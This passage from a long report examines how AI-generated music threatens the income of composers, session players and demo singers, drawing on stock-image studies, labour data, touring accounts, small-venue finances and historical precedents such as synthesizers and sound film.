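More detailed labels would help. Germans in the survey most often wanted to know how the artist had used AI. The music supervisor Frederic Schindler has proposed a "Music Facts" label, modelled on American nutrition labels, that would put every track into one of four categories according to its origin. Separate entries for the words, music, vocals and instruments would give listeners more information, but somebody would have to check them. Deezer's new filter won't cover AI-assisted tracks, which its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says are harder to detect (Terroy, 2026, *Deezer to launch AI music filter*). For now, listeners have to trust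 what musicians and their record companies tell them.

The law won't require labels on all music made with AI soon. Friedrichsen and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires labels for some uses of AI, but musicians can use AI for lyrics or a backing part without a label as long as a person has final control.

The weakness of labels for AI-assisted music matters most to session players and backing singers. A listener may buy an album because she likes the songwriter, and a badge can confirm that the songwriter is real. It doesn't show whether the gospel choir on the chorus is real too, and none of these experiments tested whether listeners would pay more for a real one. Session musicians' fees therefore depend mostly on whether the songwriter or producer still wants to hire them.

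## Music made to order for advertising, film, games and sessions

Musicians who make recordings for businesses are the most exposed to AI. Their customers want usable music at a low price, audiences rarely ask who made it, and the instructions a composer receives often work as an AI prompt. The best evidence of what may follow is from stock images, where sales of human-made images fell by 28% when a large marketplace began to accept AI-generated ones. The evidence from music is mostly composers' and studios' own accounts, some of which describe a sharp loss of advertising work.

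### Jobs that a prompt can replace

Advertisers can often describe the music they want in one sentence. For *Generative AI-Enabled Music Generation in Marketing and Consumer Response*, Iversen (2026) sent a human producer and two AI generators the same brief: "Happy, upbeat, summer hip-hop beat for a drink commercial". All three delivered a track without further instructions.

Other jobs are harder to describe in a prompt. Contracts are private and rates vary widely, so the American fees below are only a rough guide.

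| Work | Rough fee | What still protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising music and jingles | Hundreds of dollars for a local advert, $10,000 or more for a national campaign | Revisions, and the client's wish to own the tune |
| Production music | Up to about $1,500 a track, often nothing, plus a share of licence fees and royalties | The library's assurance that the track is legally safe |
| Game scores | $300 to $2,500 per finished minute | Music that has to change with the play |
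| Film and television scores | A few thousand dollars for an episode, far more for a big film | The director's trust |
| Demo singing | $100 to $400 a song | Very little |
| Session playing | About $500 for three hours at union rates | Union agreements, and producers who want a particular player |

Demo singers have the weakest position. Songwriters hire them to record new songs that they can offer to stars or publishers. A generator that can sing the lyrics does the same job, and the songwriter doesn't risk disappointing an audience, because only a few people hear the recording and nobody sells it.

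Production music is nearly as exposed because the customer already chooses a finished track from a catalogue without speaking to the composer. Film composers are far less exposed. A director may not know what a scene needs until she has rejected several versions, and she wants someone who understands why she rejected them. Suno's newest models make it easier to revise a track, but the director still has to decide what to ask for.

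Union agreements set minimum fees, and many require extra payment when a producer reuses a recording. But they bind only the producers who signed them, and they don't oblige anyone to hire a musician.

### Why buyers worry about who owns the music

In the United States, copyright protects only what a person has created, and the Copyright Office doesn't accept a prompt alone as authorship. If a bank generates a jingle from a prompt and a competitor copies the tune, the bank probably can't sue for copyright infringement. If a composer had written the jingle, the bank could have bought the copyright and stopped the competitor.

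The lack of copyright in AI-generated music protects composers of themes and jingles much better than composers of background music. It matters when a company wants to be known by its music, but hardly matters for the background to a two-week Instagram advert, which no competitor would bother to copy. Even for a jingle, a company may need less of a composer's time than before, since copyright can cover lyrics a person wrote or parts a person added to a generated track.

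Buyers also worry that an AI-generated track might infringe somebody else's copyright. In Hypebot's *Why AI Tracks Put Music Supervisors in an Impossible Position* (2026), Chris Castle explains the problem for music supervisors, who choose and license music for films, series and adverts. If a song samples an older recording, the supervisor can find the owner and pay for permission. With a track from Suno or Udio, she often can't tell whose music influenced it, and the production may have trouble insuring itself against a claim. Castle adds that many people offer supervisors AI-generated tracks without disclosing that AI was used.

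Castle is a fierce critic of AI companies, but a studio's lawyers have good reason to share this concern, because a lawsuit could cost far more than hiring a composer. The concern should ease as generators switch to licensed training music, as Suno has begun to do with the Warner and BMG catalogues. Licensed training would not solve the bank's problem, because the output would still have no human author.

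### What composers and studios report

Some advertisers now choose an AI-generated track first and hire a composer afterwards. Antony Partos says advertising companies have asked his Sydney studio to recreate AI-generated music for television commercials after the client had approved it (The Queenslander, *Artful Dodger soundtrack composer asked to fix AI music*, 2026). He won't name the clients but says they include fast-food chains and streaming platforms.

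Legal caution could explain such requests, although Partos suspects the companies want composers to make AI music look legitimate. The client can own a new recording by human players, but probably not the copyright in the tune, because the composer only copied the tune. If the contract also makes her guarantee that the music is original, she takes on a risk she can't assess.

Cornel Wilczek, a film composer and vice president of the Australian Guild of Screen Composers, closed his Melbourne studio in 2025 and let seven staff go after almost all of his advertising work disappeared. He says most of the calls he got that year were requests to make AI-generated tracks sound more human. Advertising budgets were shrinking at the same time, so AI may not be the only cause. Wilczek now works alone on film and television scores and hires freelancers when he needs them, which fits the idea that scoring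 is safer than advertising. But he sees more AI music in television and low-budget short films, where many film composers start out.

CNA's *Singapore music studios feel the squeeze as clients turn to AI-generated content* (2026) reports that some firms' project budgets have fallen by up to 60% as AI becomes common in music and voiceovers. The 60% figure is the worst case, and struggling studios are the most likely to talk to a journalist.

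Surveys cover more people but mostly measure opinions. PRS, the British collecting society for songwriters and composers, asked more than 2,600 of its members about AI, and 76% said it could harm their livelihoods, according to Complete Music Update (2026). The share was lower when PRS ran a similar survey in 2023. We can't tell from either result how many members had lost a commission.

Berklee College of Music's *Berklee Study Reveals Video Has Become Essential to Music Careers* (2026) reports that 19% of more than 1,000 video creators, musicians, marketers and music supervisors used generative AI to find or create music for videos. More of them saved sounds from TikTok and Instagram (45.5%), used YouTube's audio library (41.4%) or took music from their editing app (34.6%). Much of this music costs the video maker nothing extra, so a creator who switches from YouTube's library to Suno doesn't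 take a commission away from a composer. Composers had already lost much of this market to free music, or may never have had it.

Many people in this business dislike AI-generated work. Hypebot's *Where artists draw the line on AI* (2026) reports that only 6.7% of the 1,792 creative professionals surveyed by the music library Uppbeat found fully AI-generated content acceptable. Uppbeat licenses music to video makers, so it benefits from this result. A marketing manager who says she rejects AI-generated content may also still use it when she has a deadline and no music budget.

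### AI music in a real advertising campaign

Well-known brands have rarely admitted to using AI music. Iversen found one clear example, the American seafood chain Red Lobster, which published 30 AI-generated songs about its cheese biscuits in early 2024. The songs were a joke that depended on their number, so the chain might never have commissioned 30 songs from a composer.

Iversen tested AI music in an ordinary advert by making two versions of a 15-second animated video for a German paint company. One had an AI track from Suno and the other a free track from the website Pixabay. Both ran on Facebook and Instagram for ten days in late 2024, each with a budget of €10 a day. People clicked on the AI version in 0.89% of showings (206 of 23,055) and on the Pixabay version in 0.83% (246 of 29,625). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

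The test was too small to show that the two tracks worked equally well. Within its margin of error, the AI track could have drawn anywhere from about 12% fewer clicks than the free track to 28% more. Iversen didn't test a version without music, so we can't tell whether the music affected clicks. And because the AI track was compared with a free one, we learn little about whether an advertiser would lose customers by giving up a commissioned track.

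Iversen's listening test did include a professional. In the test, 41 people in Germany rated the three responses to the drink-commercial brief on a five-point scale, without knowing who had made each track. Suno's track scored much higher than the human producer's for fitting the brief (4.05 against 2.85) and melodiousness (3.98 against 3.00), but much lower for creativity (2.46 against 3.54). Their overall ratings were about equal.

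One track by one producer can't represent the profession. The producer also couldn't ask the client questions or revise the track, which are two of the main reasons to hire a person, while Iversen chose the better of two Suno tracks. But many low-budget advertising jobs probably work this way, and for those the result is bad for composers.

### What happened when an image marketplace accepted AI

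*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest marketplaces for stock images. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-generated images if they labelled them, and it began accepting them about six months later. For legal reasons, it continued to ban these images from searches for brands such as Starbucks or Chanel.

The ban created a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam collected about 3.3 million images from 1,841 narrow search terms, such as "tennis ball", and treated each term as a small market. AI images could enter about 1,445 of these markets but not the 395 brand markets. They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed. If uploads of human-made images fell by 20% in the open markets and by 5% in the brand markets, they would attribute the 15-point gap to AI. Anything that affected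 both groups equally, such as a weak economy, would cancel out.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives revised estimates of AI's effect:

| | All images | Human-made images only |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

AI's share of a market can be much larger than the share of sales that human artists lose. Suppose an open market used to sell 100 images a month, all made by people. On these estimates, it would now sell 182, of which 72 would be human-made and 110 AI-generated. AI would have 60% of sales, but human artists would have lost only 28% of theirs, because most of the AI sales would be additional. These figures are approximate, and the 2025 draft put the growth in total sales at only about half as much.

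That distinction matters for CISAC's forecast that AI will take about 60% of music libraries' revenue. If the invented British musician's £16,000 income from commissions and production music fell by 28%, she would have £31,520 left after costs, £4,480 less than before. She would still earn more than the £27,000 office job pays, but less than the British median wage.

The number of human artists fell by about as much as their sales, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. Those who stayed may still have sold fewer images than before. The quality of human-made images rose slightly, which suggests that weaker artists left. If those artists had also sold less than the others, their departure would have raised the average and could have hidden a fall in sales among those who stayed.

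Some artists left before they faced AI competition on the site. In the six months after the announcement, new human-made images fell by about 14% in the open markets compared with the brand markets. Artists may have expected lower income and stopped early, which would also be an effect of AI. But the two groups of markets could also have been diverging for other reasons.

Legal requirements gave human artists limited protection. Pictures of people need signed permission from the model, which is harder to provide for an AI-generated face. Human artists reduced their uploads less in markets for these pictures than in other markets, but their sales fell by about the same percentage in both. Legal certainty may likewise encourage composers to keep supplying music libraries without preventing a fall in their sales.

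### Which of these results apply to music

Stanford Graduate School of Business presents the study as a preview of the future of music, novels and films. It fits production music best, because the buyers are businesses that search by keyword, and many pay a subscription for a set number of items. If a customer pays $30 for ten images, the artist gets about a third of the price, or $1 per image. Someone who earns so little per sale has to make a lot of images, which AI can do very well.

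Established library composers may be able to keep earning a living for longer than photographers. Buyers on the image marketplace prefer pictures that nobody has used before, and most images never sell. A good piece of production music can sell many times over several years and earn royalties whenever a broadcaster plays it, so a composer's old tracks can support her while sales of new ones fall.

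In another respect, the image study may understate the danger. Its comparison partly misses the loss when an advertiser cancels a subscription and generates all its own pictures, because that advertiser buys fewer images in both the open markets and the brand markets. Goldberg and Lam think this was uncommon because customers came to the marketplace for legally safe images. It may be more common for video makers to use Suno instead of a music library.

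For commissioned scores, a study of the Japanese art site Pixiv offers a better parallel. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found that illustrators who didn't mainly use AI posted significantly less after a well-known image generator came out, while comic artists were less affected. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to a comic's need for the same style from one picture to the next. A film score has a similar need because its themes return and change over two hours, while a single library track is more like an illustration. Score composers will keep this advantage only as long as generators struggle with consistency.

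### Why stable average earnings prove little

News reports that AI hasn't lowered artists' pay are based on *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2025), a study by Christos Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University. Its American data on pay and employment cover 2017 to 2024. Only its survey data on AI use and wellbeing run to 2025, so the study can't show that earnings held up that year.

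In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis compared arts occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect only a little. He used an exposure measure, published by other researchers in 2024, that estimates the share of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or help with. That share is about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.50 for disc jockeys, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers. If AI were reducing artists' pay, earnings in the more exposed occupations should have fallen behind earnings in the less exposed ones after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

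The differences in earnings between occupations more and less exposed to generative AI were close to zero and sometimes slightly positive. Employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 on some estimates but not on others. Makridis (2026), in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, notes that companies can cut hiring and contracts before wages adjust, so job losses might appear first.

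For musicians, this is weak evidence of safety. Suno launched in late 2023, so the pay data cover only about one year in which a customer could easily generate a finished song. The study also measures exposure to language models. A session singer whom Suno can replace might score low because ChatGPT can't sing, which would put her in the group AI hardly affects. If AI harmed both groups, comparing them would show little of the harm.

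Occupational averages can also hide large losses. The category "music directors and composers" includes people who lead choirs and orchestras. If one in five people in it wrote advertising music and their income fell by 30%, the average would fall by only 6%, which a survey could easily miss. Composers who left for another occupation would no longer be counted in the average.

The data on working hours are less reassuring than the data on pay. Among artists in the more exposed occupations, hours rose and stayed high through 2024, while a modest rise in earnings in 2023 partly faded the next year. If people work more for about the same money, their hourly pay has fallen. But hours began to rise in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't explain the whole increase. Makridis cautions that his study covers only the early days of generative AI (W. P. Carey School of Business, *Post-ChatGPT*,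 2026).

Studies of individual freelance jobs can detect a change sooner. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations on a large online platform got less work and earned less after ChatGPT came out. Image generators had similar effects. The study isn't about music, but a composer who works from commission to commission is more like those freelancers than like a salaried choir director.

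### What synthesizers and drum machines replaced

Musicians have faced machines in the recording studio before. Synthesizers spread in the 1970s, and in 1980 the American engineer Roger Linn released the LM-1, a drum machine that played recordings of real drums. In 1982, the central London branch of the British Musicians' Union voted to ban synthesizers and drum machines after the singer Barry Manilow toured with synthesizers in place of an orchestra. The national union never adopted the ban.

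The London members were right about the threat. Producers of adverts, television music and pop records hired fewer string and brass players for routine parts, and songwriters no longer needed a drummer to make a demo. The best-known players kept working, and expensive films kept using orchestras.

New jobs appeared for people who could operate the machines. Some session drummers learned to program drum machines, and keyboard players specialized in synthesizer sounds. From 1984, Jan Hammer wrote and played the scores for the television series *Miami Vice* largely by himself, and his theme reached number one in the United States in 1985. A traditional score would have needed a room full of players every week. Much of the money therefore moved from the players to the composer, who could earn a good living from work that would once have given several musicians smaller incomes.

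Cheap synthesizers and samplers also let composers produce whole tracks at home, which made production music a business that one person could run. These composers, whom AI now threatens most, owe much of their trade to the machines that displaced session players.

The comparison with synthesizers is only partly encouraging because, as Moons points out, a synthesizer still needs a musician, whereas an advertiser can now type the brief into Suno without hiring anyone.

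The clearest new job so far is repairing AI-generated tracks, the work that Wilczek's callers wanted. It may not replace the income from composing. A composer who writes a television theme can collect royalties for as long as broadcasters use it, but one who only makes a generated tune sound more human may have no claim to authorship and so earn only the repair fee.

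## How many livings live performance can support

Concert revenue is at a record high, but a few large tours take much of it. British ticket sales probably support at most about 6,000 full-time livings below the level of the stars, and many bands that sell out small venues earn little or nothing. Teaching probably supports more people than touring does. Neither could quickly provide work for thousands of composers and session players who had lost their recorded work to AI.

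### Record revenue and who gets it

The concert industry argues that AI can copy a recording but not the experience of seeing a performer in person. *Driven By Global Growth, Live Nation Posts $10.1B In Q3 Revenue* (Lind, 2026) quotes Michael Rapino, who runs Live Nation, the world's largest concert promoter, as saying that "the one thing that can't be replicated is being there". Live Nation's concerts brought in $8.7 billion between July and September 2026, 20% more than a year earlier. The company expects nearly 180 million people at its shows in 2026, up from 159 million in 2025.

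Revenue is a poor measure of how many musicians can earn a living, though. Live Nation says it spent nearly $15 billion on "artists and shows" in 2025, but that figure includes far more than musicians' pay. Live Nation (2026) also reports that ticket sales grew strongly at stadiums, arenas and amphitheatres, where most musicians never play.

The British music industry grew in 2025 but added few jobs. According to UK Music's *This Is Music 2026*, its contribution to the economy rose by 5.7%, to £8.4 billion, partly thanks to stadium tours by Oasis, Coldplay and Dua Lipa. Employment rose by only 0.3%, to the equivalent of 220,500 full-time jobs, including managers, engineers and venue staff. Top and mid-level artists reported strong income growth, while the incomes of music creators with average earnings didn't keep up with inflation.

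The world's 100 biggest tours, as ranked by the trade magazine Pollstar, grossed $3.16 billion in the six months to mid-May 2026, a record for the half-year (Allen and Gensler, *Mid-Year Business Analysis*, 2026). The ten biggest took 36% of that, and the Puerto Rican star Bad Bunny alone grossed $225 million from 27 concerts. Britain's 801 grassroots venues, the small clubs and halls where most bands start, earned about £179 million (roughly $244 million) from about 123,000 live music events in a whole year, according to Music Venue Trust's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

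This concentration is much older than today's AI music generators. The economist Alan Krueger found in *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005) that the top 1% of artists took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003.

Further growth may also be harder. The top 100 acts played 18% more shows than a year earlier, but the average show grossed 5% less, and their revenue in North America hardly rose. Luminate's *Live Music 2026* (2026) finds that the share of Americans who go to concerts is steady and that the average fan goes to more of them, so promoters there are mostly selling more tickets to the same people. Several well-known acts cancelled tours in 2026, which Fortune (2026) attributes to rising costs and an average ticket price of $144, up from $115 the year before. However, Pollstar's average for the top 100 tours is just under $120 and has barely changed.

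### What a small tour pays

Los Campesinos!'s *In The Black Stuff* (2025) lists everything the Welsh indie band earned and spent on one concert in Dublin, which sold all 520 tickets in two hours. The table compares these accounts with those of an imagined trio that draws the same crowd and brings one sound engineer. The trio and its engineer fly to Dublin, hire equipment there for the same amount the band spent on its van and ferry, and spend as much per person as the band on everything else.

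| | Los Campesinos!: 7 players, 3 crew | Imagined trio: 3 players, 1 crew |
|---|---|---|
| Fee, after the agent's 10% and other deductions | £3,163 | £3,163 |
| Profit on merchandise | £2,989 | £2,989 |
| Flights and local travel | −£1,889 | −£909 |
| Transporting or hiring equipment | −£1,739 | −£1,739 |
| Lodging | −£1,439 | −£576 |
| Food | −£497 | −£199 |
| Crew wages | −£2,300 | −£767 |
| **Result** | **−£1,712** | **£1,962** |
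| **Per player** | **−£245** | **£654** |

Los Campesinos! made a loss even though the members paid themselves nothing and designed their own poster. They admit that they value comfort over profit, and a faster schedule could have saved them a night's hotel bill. Still, the number of players matters most to whether touring is profitable. A band can improve its finances by dropping members or replacing them with backing tracks, but then the same audience supports fewer musicians.

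A longer tour works better because the band can spread the cost of visas, rehearsals and transport over more shows. Los Campesinos! played 11 concerts in the United States and Canada in June 2024, ten of which sold out. Hypebot's *The Brutal Reality of Touring* reports that the tour would have lost about $2,800 without merchandise sales but made about $51,000 with them, or about $7,200 per member for just over two weeks. AceShowbiz's *How Much Los Campesinos! Earned and Spent on Their 2024 North American* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the band's own post, puts the costs at about £102,000, including £46,000 for the bus and driver.

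Each member's share was worth about £5,500. To reach the British median wage of about £34,000, the band would need at least six tours like this every year. It would also have to spend nothing on its next album, which is where the merchandise money goes. All the members have day jobs, and the band says there wouldn't be enough demand to support seven people even if they gave those jobs up.

The Fence's *Burning Cash at the Wah Wah Hut* describes a ten-day British tour by Fickle Friends, whose first album reached the top ten. At list prices, the tour cost about £29,000, not counting a video shoot. The band sold more than £13,000 of merchandise after spending £7,000 on new stock, and fees per show ranged from three to four figures. When the writer asked the drummer, her fiancé, how much the band would pay itself, he laughed. The hired guitarist, however, cost about £3,600 for five days of rehearsal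 and ten days of touring. At that rate of £240 a day, he could earn the median annual wage in 142 days. A session player may therefore be able to make a living from touring even when the bands that hire him can't.

Bands that lose money have more reason to publish their accounts than bands that do well, but these cases don't seem unusual. Pirate's *Despite Record Ticket Prices, Only 17% of Artists Report Increased Gig Fees*, a survey of 1,700 musicians and DJs by a studio rental company, found that 72% of those who toured made no profit. About half broke even and a quarter lost money. Support acts can lose a great deal. The British metal band Vexed spent £34,370 of its own money on a 24-date tour, according to Louder (2025).

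Tours could lose money even before generative AI. The American duo Pomplamoose took in $136,000 on a 28-day tour in 2014 and lost $11,819 (Alternative Press, *This band made $136,000 on a 28-day tour and still lost money*).

Touring also favours people who already have money, because a band pays for most of a tour before it earns anything. Rolling Stone India reports that the London band Dry Cleaning called off a 21-date North American tour despite good ticket sales, because visa delays and upfront costs made its manager worry about cash flow. Louder (2026) reports that Serena Cherry of the metal band Svalbard said touring musicians now need a privileged background. She has to pay rent every month whether or not a tour makes money.

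Musicians with more modest success can still need a second job. A member of the American band Tigers Jaw says in Michigan Public's *As the Live Nation trial continues, how do artists actually feel about* (2026) that the band has had "plenty of success" on tour but that its members still work side jobs between tours. Country 103.7 (2026) reports that almost 60% of the music professionals who answered a 2025 census in Charlotte, North Carolina, relied on work outside music, and that musicians there made about $29,000 a year from music.

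### What small venues can pay

Small venues can't easily raise the fees they pay musicians. The Music Venue Trust, a charity that supports these venues, found that 53.8% of them made no profit in 2025 and put the average profit margin for all of them at 2.5%. Other figures in its report imply margins between 1.3% and 4.4%, which would still be thin.

The venues spent £256 million on live music and earned £179 million from it. They covered the £77 million loss with bar sales, private hire and other income. The average ticketed event drew 122 people, and the average ticket cost £11.56.

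The Trust counted 1,058,462 individual performances, with 8.6 performers at an average live music event. If performers had received every pound the venues earned from live music, each would have got £169 a night and would have needed 201 nights a year to reach £34,000, before paying for petrol. But some of the money goes to promoters, engineers and security staff. If a third of what the venues spent on live music reached performers, it would fund 2,500 livings at the median wage. Hardly any performer earns a full living from it, because the money is divided among a huge number of part-time players.

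Thirty venues closed for good in the year to July 2025, and another 48 stopped qualifying as grassroots music venues. But the Trust recognised 69 new ones, so the total fell only from 810 to 801, the smallest drop since 2018. Closures were far more frequent in 2023, at two a week, according to a hearing in the UK Parliament (2025).

The shrinking touring circuit may hurt musicians more than the closures. The Trust says that major promoters are not active at 475 of the 801 venues, and that more than 175 towns and cities are no longer regular stops on national tours. Its report puts the combined population of those places at 35 million, but a statement from the Music Venue Trust (2026) puts it at 25 million. Either way, bands are missing a large potential audience.

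### How many livings a national concert market can pay

People who travelled to concerts and festivals in Britain, from within the country or abroad, spent £11.2 billion in 2025, including on hotels, restaurants and transport. That total would pay the median wage to about 330,000 people, more than the whole industry's workforce, but not all of it goes to musicians. To estimate how many musicians the market can support, we have to work out how much of the ticket money reaches them.

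*Oasis, Beyoncé and Dua Lipa Help Attract Massive 26.8% Increase in Overseas* (Gumble, 2026) gives the number of music tourists as 24.7 million. The other figures in this table are assumptions.

| Step | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket sales | 24.7 million tickets at £70, plus local audiences and small venues | £2,000 million |
| After VAT | The price includes 20% tax | £1,667 million |
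| Artists' share | Artists get 60%, venues and promoters the rest | £1,000 million |
| After touring costs | Crew, travel, production and commissions take 60% | £400 million |
| Left for acts below the stars | Stars take 60% of the profit | £160 million |
| Pay for hired players | 5% of the artists' share, out of touring costs | £50 million |

Hired players and acts below the stars therefore share £210 million, enough for about 6,200 livings of £34,000 each. That number depends most on the stars' share of the profit. It would fall to about 3,800 if they took 80% and rise to about 8,500 if they took 40%.

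The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because it divides the money into portions of exactly £34,000. If half of the £160 million went to people with day jobs, such as the members of Los Campesinos!, only about 3,800 full-time livings would remain. The estimate could still be somewhat too low, because it leaves out merchandise and assumes that British musicians earn as much abroad as foreign musicians earn in Britain.

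On these assumptions, only about 10p of every extra pound spent on tickets reaches musicians below star level. If 1,000 composers lost all their work to AI and tried to earn the median wage from concerts instead, annual ticket sales would have to rise by about £320 million, or 16%, to support them without taking money from other performers. Growth of that size is possible over several years, but if most of it went to stadium tours, it would create far fewer than 1,000 livings.

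### Why live music keeps getting more expensive

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966) what is known as the cost disease, which makes it hard for performers to cover their costs. In most industries, machines let each worker produce more every year, so employers can raise wages without raising prices. A string quartet needs as much time as ever to perform a piece, but its players' pay still has to rise roughly in line with other wages, or they will eventually take other jobs.

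Suppose a quartet needs 100 hours of work for a concert, including rehearsals, and each hour costs £30. The concert costs £3,000, or £15 for each of 200 seats. A factory makes a £15 lamp with half an hour of labour at the same wage. If the factory's productivity and wages grow by 2% a year, both double in 35 years. The lamp then takes a quarter of an hour to make and still costs £15, but the concert costs £6,000, or £30 a seat. In general, if productivity and wages in the factory both grow by a fraction *g* a year, the concert's price relative to the lamp is (1 + *g*)ᵗ times as high after *t* years.

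The audience's wages have also doubled, so a seat costs them no more hours of work than before. People can therefore afford live music indefinitely, if they still want it. Live music gets more expensive because machines can't replace the four players the audience comes to hear, which also protects the players' jobs from automation.

Amplification partly offsets the cost disease by letting the same musicians play to more people. Bad Bunny sold an average of 55,000 tickets per concert, so his players' wages add very little to the price of a seat. A wedding band plays to one party and a piano teacher usually has one pupil at a time, so neither can spread the cost over more people. The cost disease therefore most affects live work that needs the most musicians per listener.

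Small venues also have this problem, though it isn't the only reason they lose money. The Trust blames higher payroll taxes for much of the financial pressure in 2025, when the number of people working at the venues fell by a fifth.

### Weddings, churches, theatres and lessons

Fewer musicians tour than do other kinds of live work. Religious organisations alone employ 43% of American musicians and singers, although many of these jobs are part-time.

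The number of available dates limits what function bands can earn. Suppose a five-piece band charges £2,000 for a wedding and spends a quarter of that on its agent, van and sound equipment. Each player gets £300 and would need 113 weddings a year to earn £34,000. Most couples marry on a summer weekend, so 50 bookings would be a good year, and each player would earn £15,000. Function work is therefore a good second income, but seldom a full one. The main competitor is still the DJ, who costs less than five musicians and was competing with bands long before AI.

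Theatre musicians work regular hours in a long run, but audiences come for the whole show and may not notice if the orchestra is slightly smaller. When Broadway musicians went on strike in 2003 over the minimum size of pit orchestras, producers prepared to use computerised "virtual orchestras". The settlement lowered the minimums. When *The Phantom of the Opera* reopened in London in 2021, it had 14 players in the pit instead of 27.

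Orchestras are among the few employers that pay musicians a full-time salary, but the cost disease makes them dependent on donors or public money. Germany has more publicly funded orchestras than almost any other country. These orchestras had about 12,000 posts in 1992, soon after reunification, and fewer than 10,000 three decades later. A Mahler symphony needs as many players as ever, so savings came from merging and closing orchestras and leaving posts empty.

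Private teaching probably provides more full livings than any of these. A teacher who charges £45 an hour and gives 42 pupils half an hour each a week, 36 weeks a year, earns just over £34,000 before costs. If 5% of Britain's roughly ten million schoolchildren took such lessons, their parents and schools would spend about £405 million a year, enough to pay almost 12,000 teachers that income. This doesn't include classroom music teachers. The 5% is a guess, but even 2.5% would support about as many people as concerts are estimated to support.

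Parents mostly pay for a child to learn to play, which an AI-generated song doesn't teach. Practice apps compete more directly with teachers because a month's use costs less than a half-hour lesson. They may take some beginners, though a child who won't practise for a teacher probably won't practise for an app. The larger risk to existing teachers is that displaced musicians start teaching too. If 3,000 newcomers joined 12,000 teachers and the number of pupils stayed the same, the average teacher would lose a fifth of her income.

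### What sound film did to cinema orchestras

Cinema musicians in the 1920s played live to paying audiences and still lost their jobs to recordings. Silent films needed accompaniment, and large American cinemas employed whole orchestras. After *The Jazz Singer*, a film with sound, drew crowds in 1927, cinemas installed loudspeakers within a few years. The historian James Kraft estimates in *Stage to Studio* (1996) that about 20,000 theatre musicians had lost their jobs by 1934, perhaps a quarter of the country's professional instrumentalists.

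The American Federation of Musicians tried to save cinema musicians' jobs by appealing to the audience. It placed newspaper advertisements that showed robots playing to unhappy listeners and asked readers to demand live music. Many people signed up in support but kept buying cinema tickets, because they went to see the film.

Some players found better jobs recording soundtracks for Hollywood studios, but a few hundred musicians could supply every cinema in the country. Radio stations and dance bands hired others, and many players taught or left music. From 1935 the government's Federal Music Project gave work to thousands of unemployed musicians. The Great Depression began two years after *The Jazz Singer*, so sound film doesn't explain all of the unemployment, but cinemas didn't rehire their orchestras when the economy recovered.

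Playing live protects a musician much more when the audience has come to see her than when she accompanies something else. A touring singer has that protection. Pit musicians, restaurant pianists and some function bands are closer to the cinema orchestras that lost their work to recorded sound.

### What file sharing did to concerts

A more hopeful precedent began in 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster let people copy recordings for free. Record sales fell, and concert revenue grew quickly over the following decade. *Supply Responses to Digital Distribution* (2012), by the economists Julie Holland Mortimer, Chris Nosko and Alan Sorensen, found that file sharing reduced album sales but increased concert revenue for less well-known artists, perhaps because more people had heard their music. File sharing made almost no difference to concert revenue for the biggest stars.

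This fits the idea that a recording advertises a concert. Someone who would never have paid $15 for an unknown band's album could download it, like it and buy a ticket. But a single company also bought up many of the main American concert promoters around 2000, and ticket prices had started to rise quickly before Napster existed. The study's comparison between artists is therefore safer evidence than the growth of the whole market.

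AI could have the opposite effect on new artists from file sharing, which spread musicians' own recordings to more people. Listeners who spend time on AI-generated tracks have less time to discover musicians, and if they like a generated track, there is no performer to see live.

Musicians can't be losing many fans to AI music at present, because it gets well under 1% of genuine listening. Established acts have little to fear, since their audiences already know them. Newcomers are more at risk, because about one in ten new tracks with a modest audience on Spotify is AI-generated. Getting noticed already takes more work than it used to. In the survey by de Rijk and Prey, 69% of musicians said they spent more time promoting their music online than they had a few years earlier, and 23% spent more than half their working time on tasks such as social media, planning tours and keeping in touch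 with fans.

A small loss of audience can greatly reduce a touring band's profit. If Los Campesinos! had earned 10% less from fees and merchandise on the North American tour, with the same costs, its profit would have fallen by more than a third, from about £38,000 to £24,000. A band that just breaks even would lose money after the same drop in income.

New artists can still find an audience without streaming, for example by posting short videos or opening for a better-known band. Opening slots depend on small venues and on tours that visit them. If AI tracks make it harder for new artists to be discovered online, the loss of touring dates outside the big cities will matter more.

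### Whether AI acts could fill venues

People will pay to see performers who aren't physically present. Hatsune Miku, a Japanese virtual singer with a synthesised voice, has appeared on stage as a projection since 2009. In London, *ABBA Voyage* has drawn large audiences since 2022 with digital versions of the band's four members as they looked in the 1970s. Live musicians accompany both acts, so virtual stars can create work for human players.

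These shows had advantages that an AI act made with Suno lacks. ABBA had fifty years of hits, and Miku had a large community of fans who wrote songs for her. *ABBA Voyage* also cost about £140 million to create, which only a very famous act could justify. AI artists on Spotify have so far built weak followings even after a hit, and people who stream a song while cooking may not want to watch it performed on a screen.

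Human singers could also perform songs made with AI. Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics for the AI singer Xania Monet, could hire a vocalist and a band and take the songs on tour. AI would still replace the songwriters and studio players, but the musicians on stage would have work, much as cover bands make a living from songs they didn't write.

Cheap AI entertainment is more likely to compete with musicians in venues that don't sell tickets, such as bars, hotels and restaurants. But venues that still hire bands even though recordings are cheap presumably want people on stage.

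## Small audiences that pay musicians directly

A musician can live on a small audience if each fan pays her enough. About 1,000 fans who spend $100 a year can support a solo artist, but a quartet needs nearly four times as many. Very few musicians seem to earn a living this way. On Patreon, where fans pay a monthly subscription, probably fewer than one paid creator in 100 earns a median American wage. Income from loyal fans is fairly safe from AI because those fans are paying for a particular person, but AI could make it harder for new musicians to find such fans.

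### The arithmetic of 1,000 true fans

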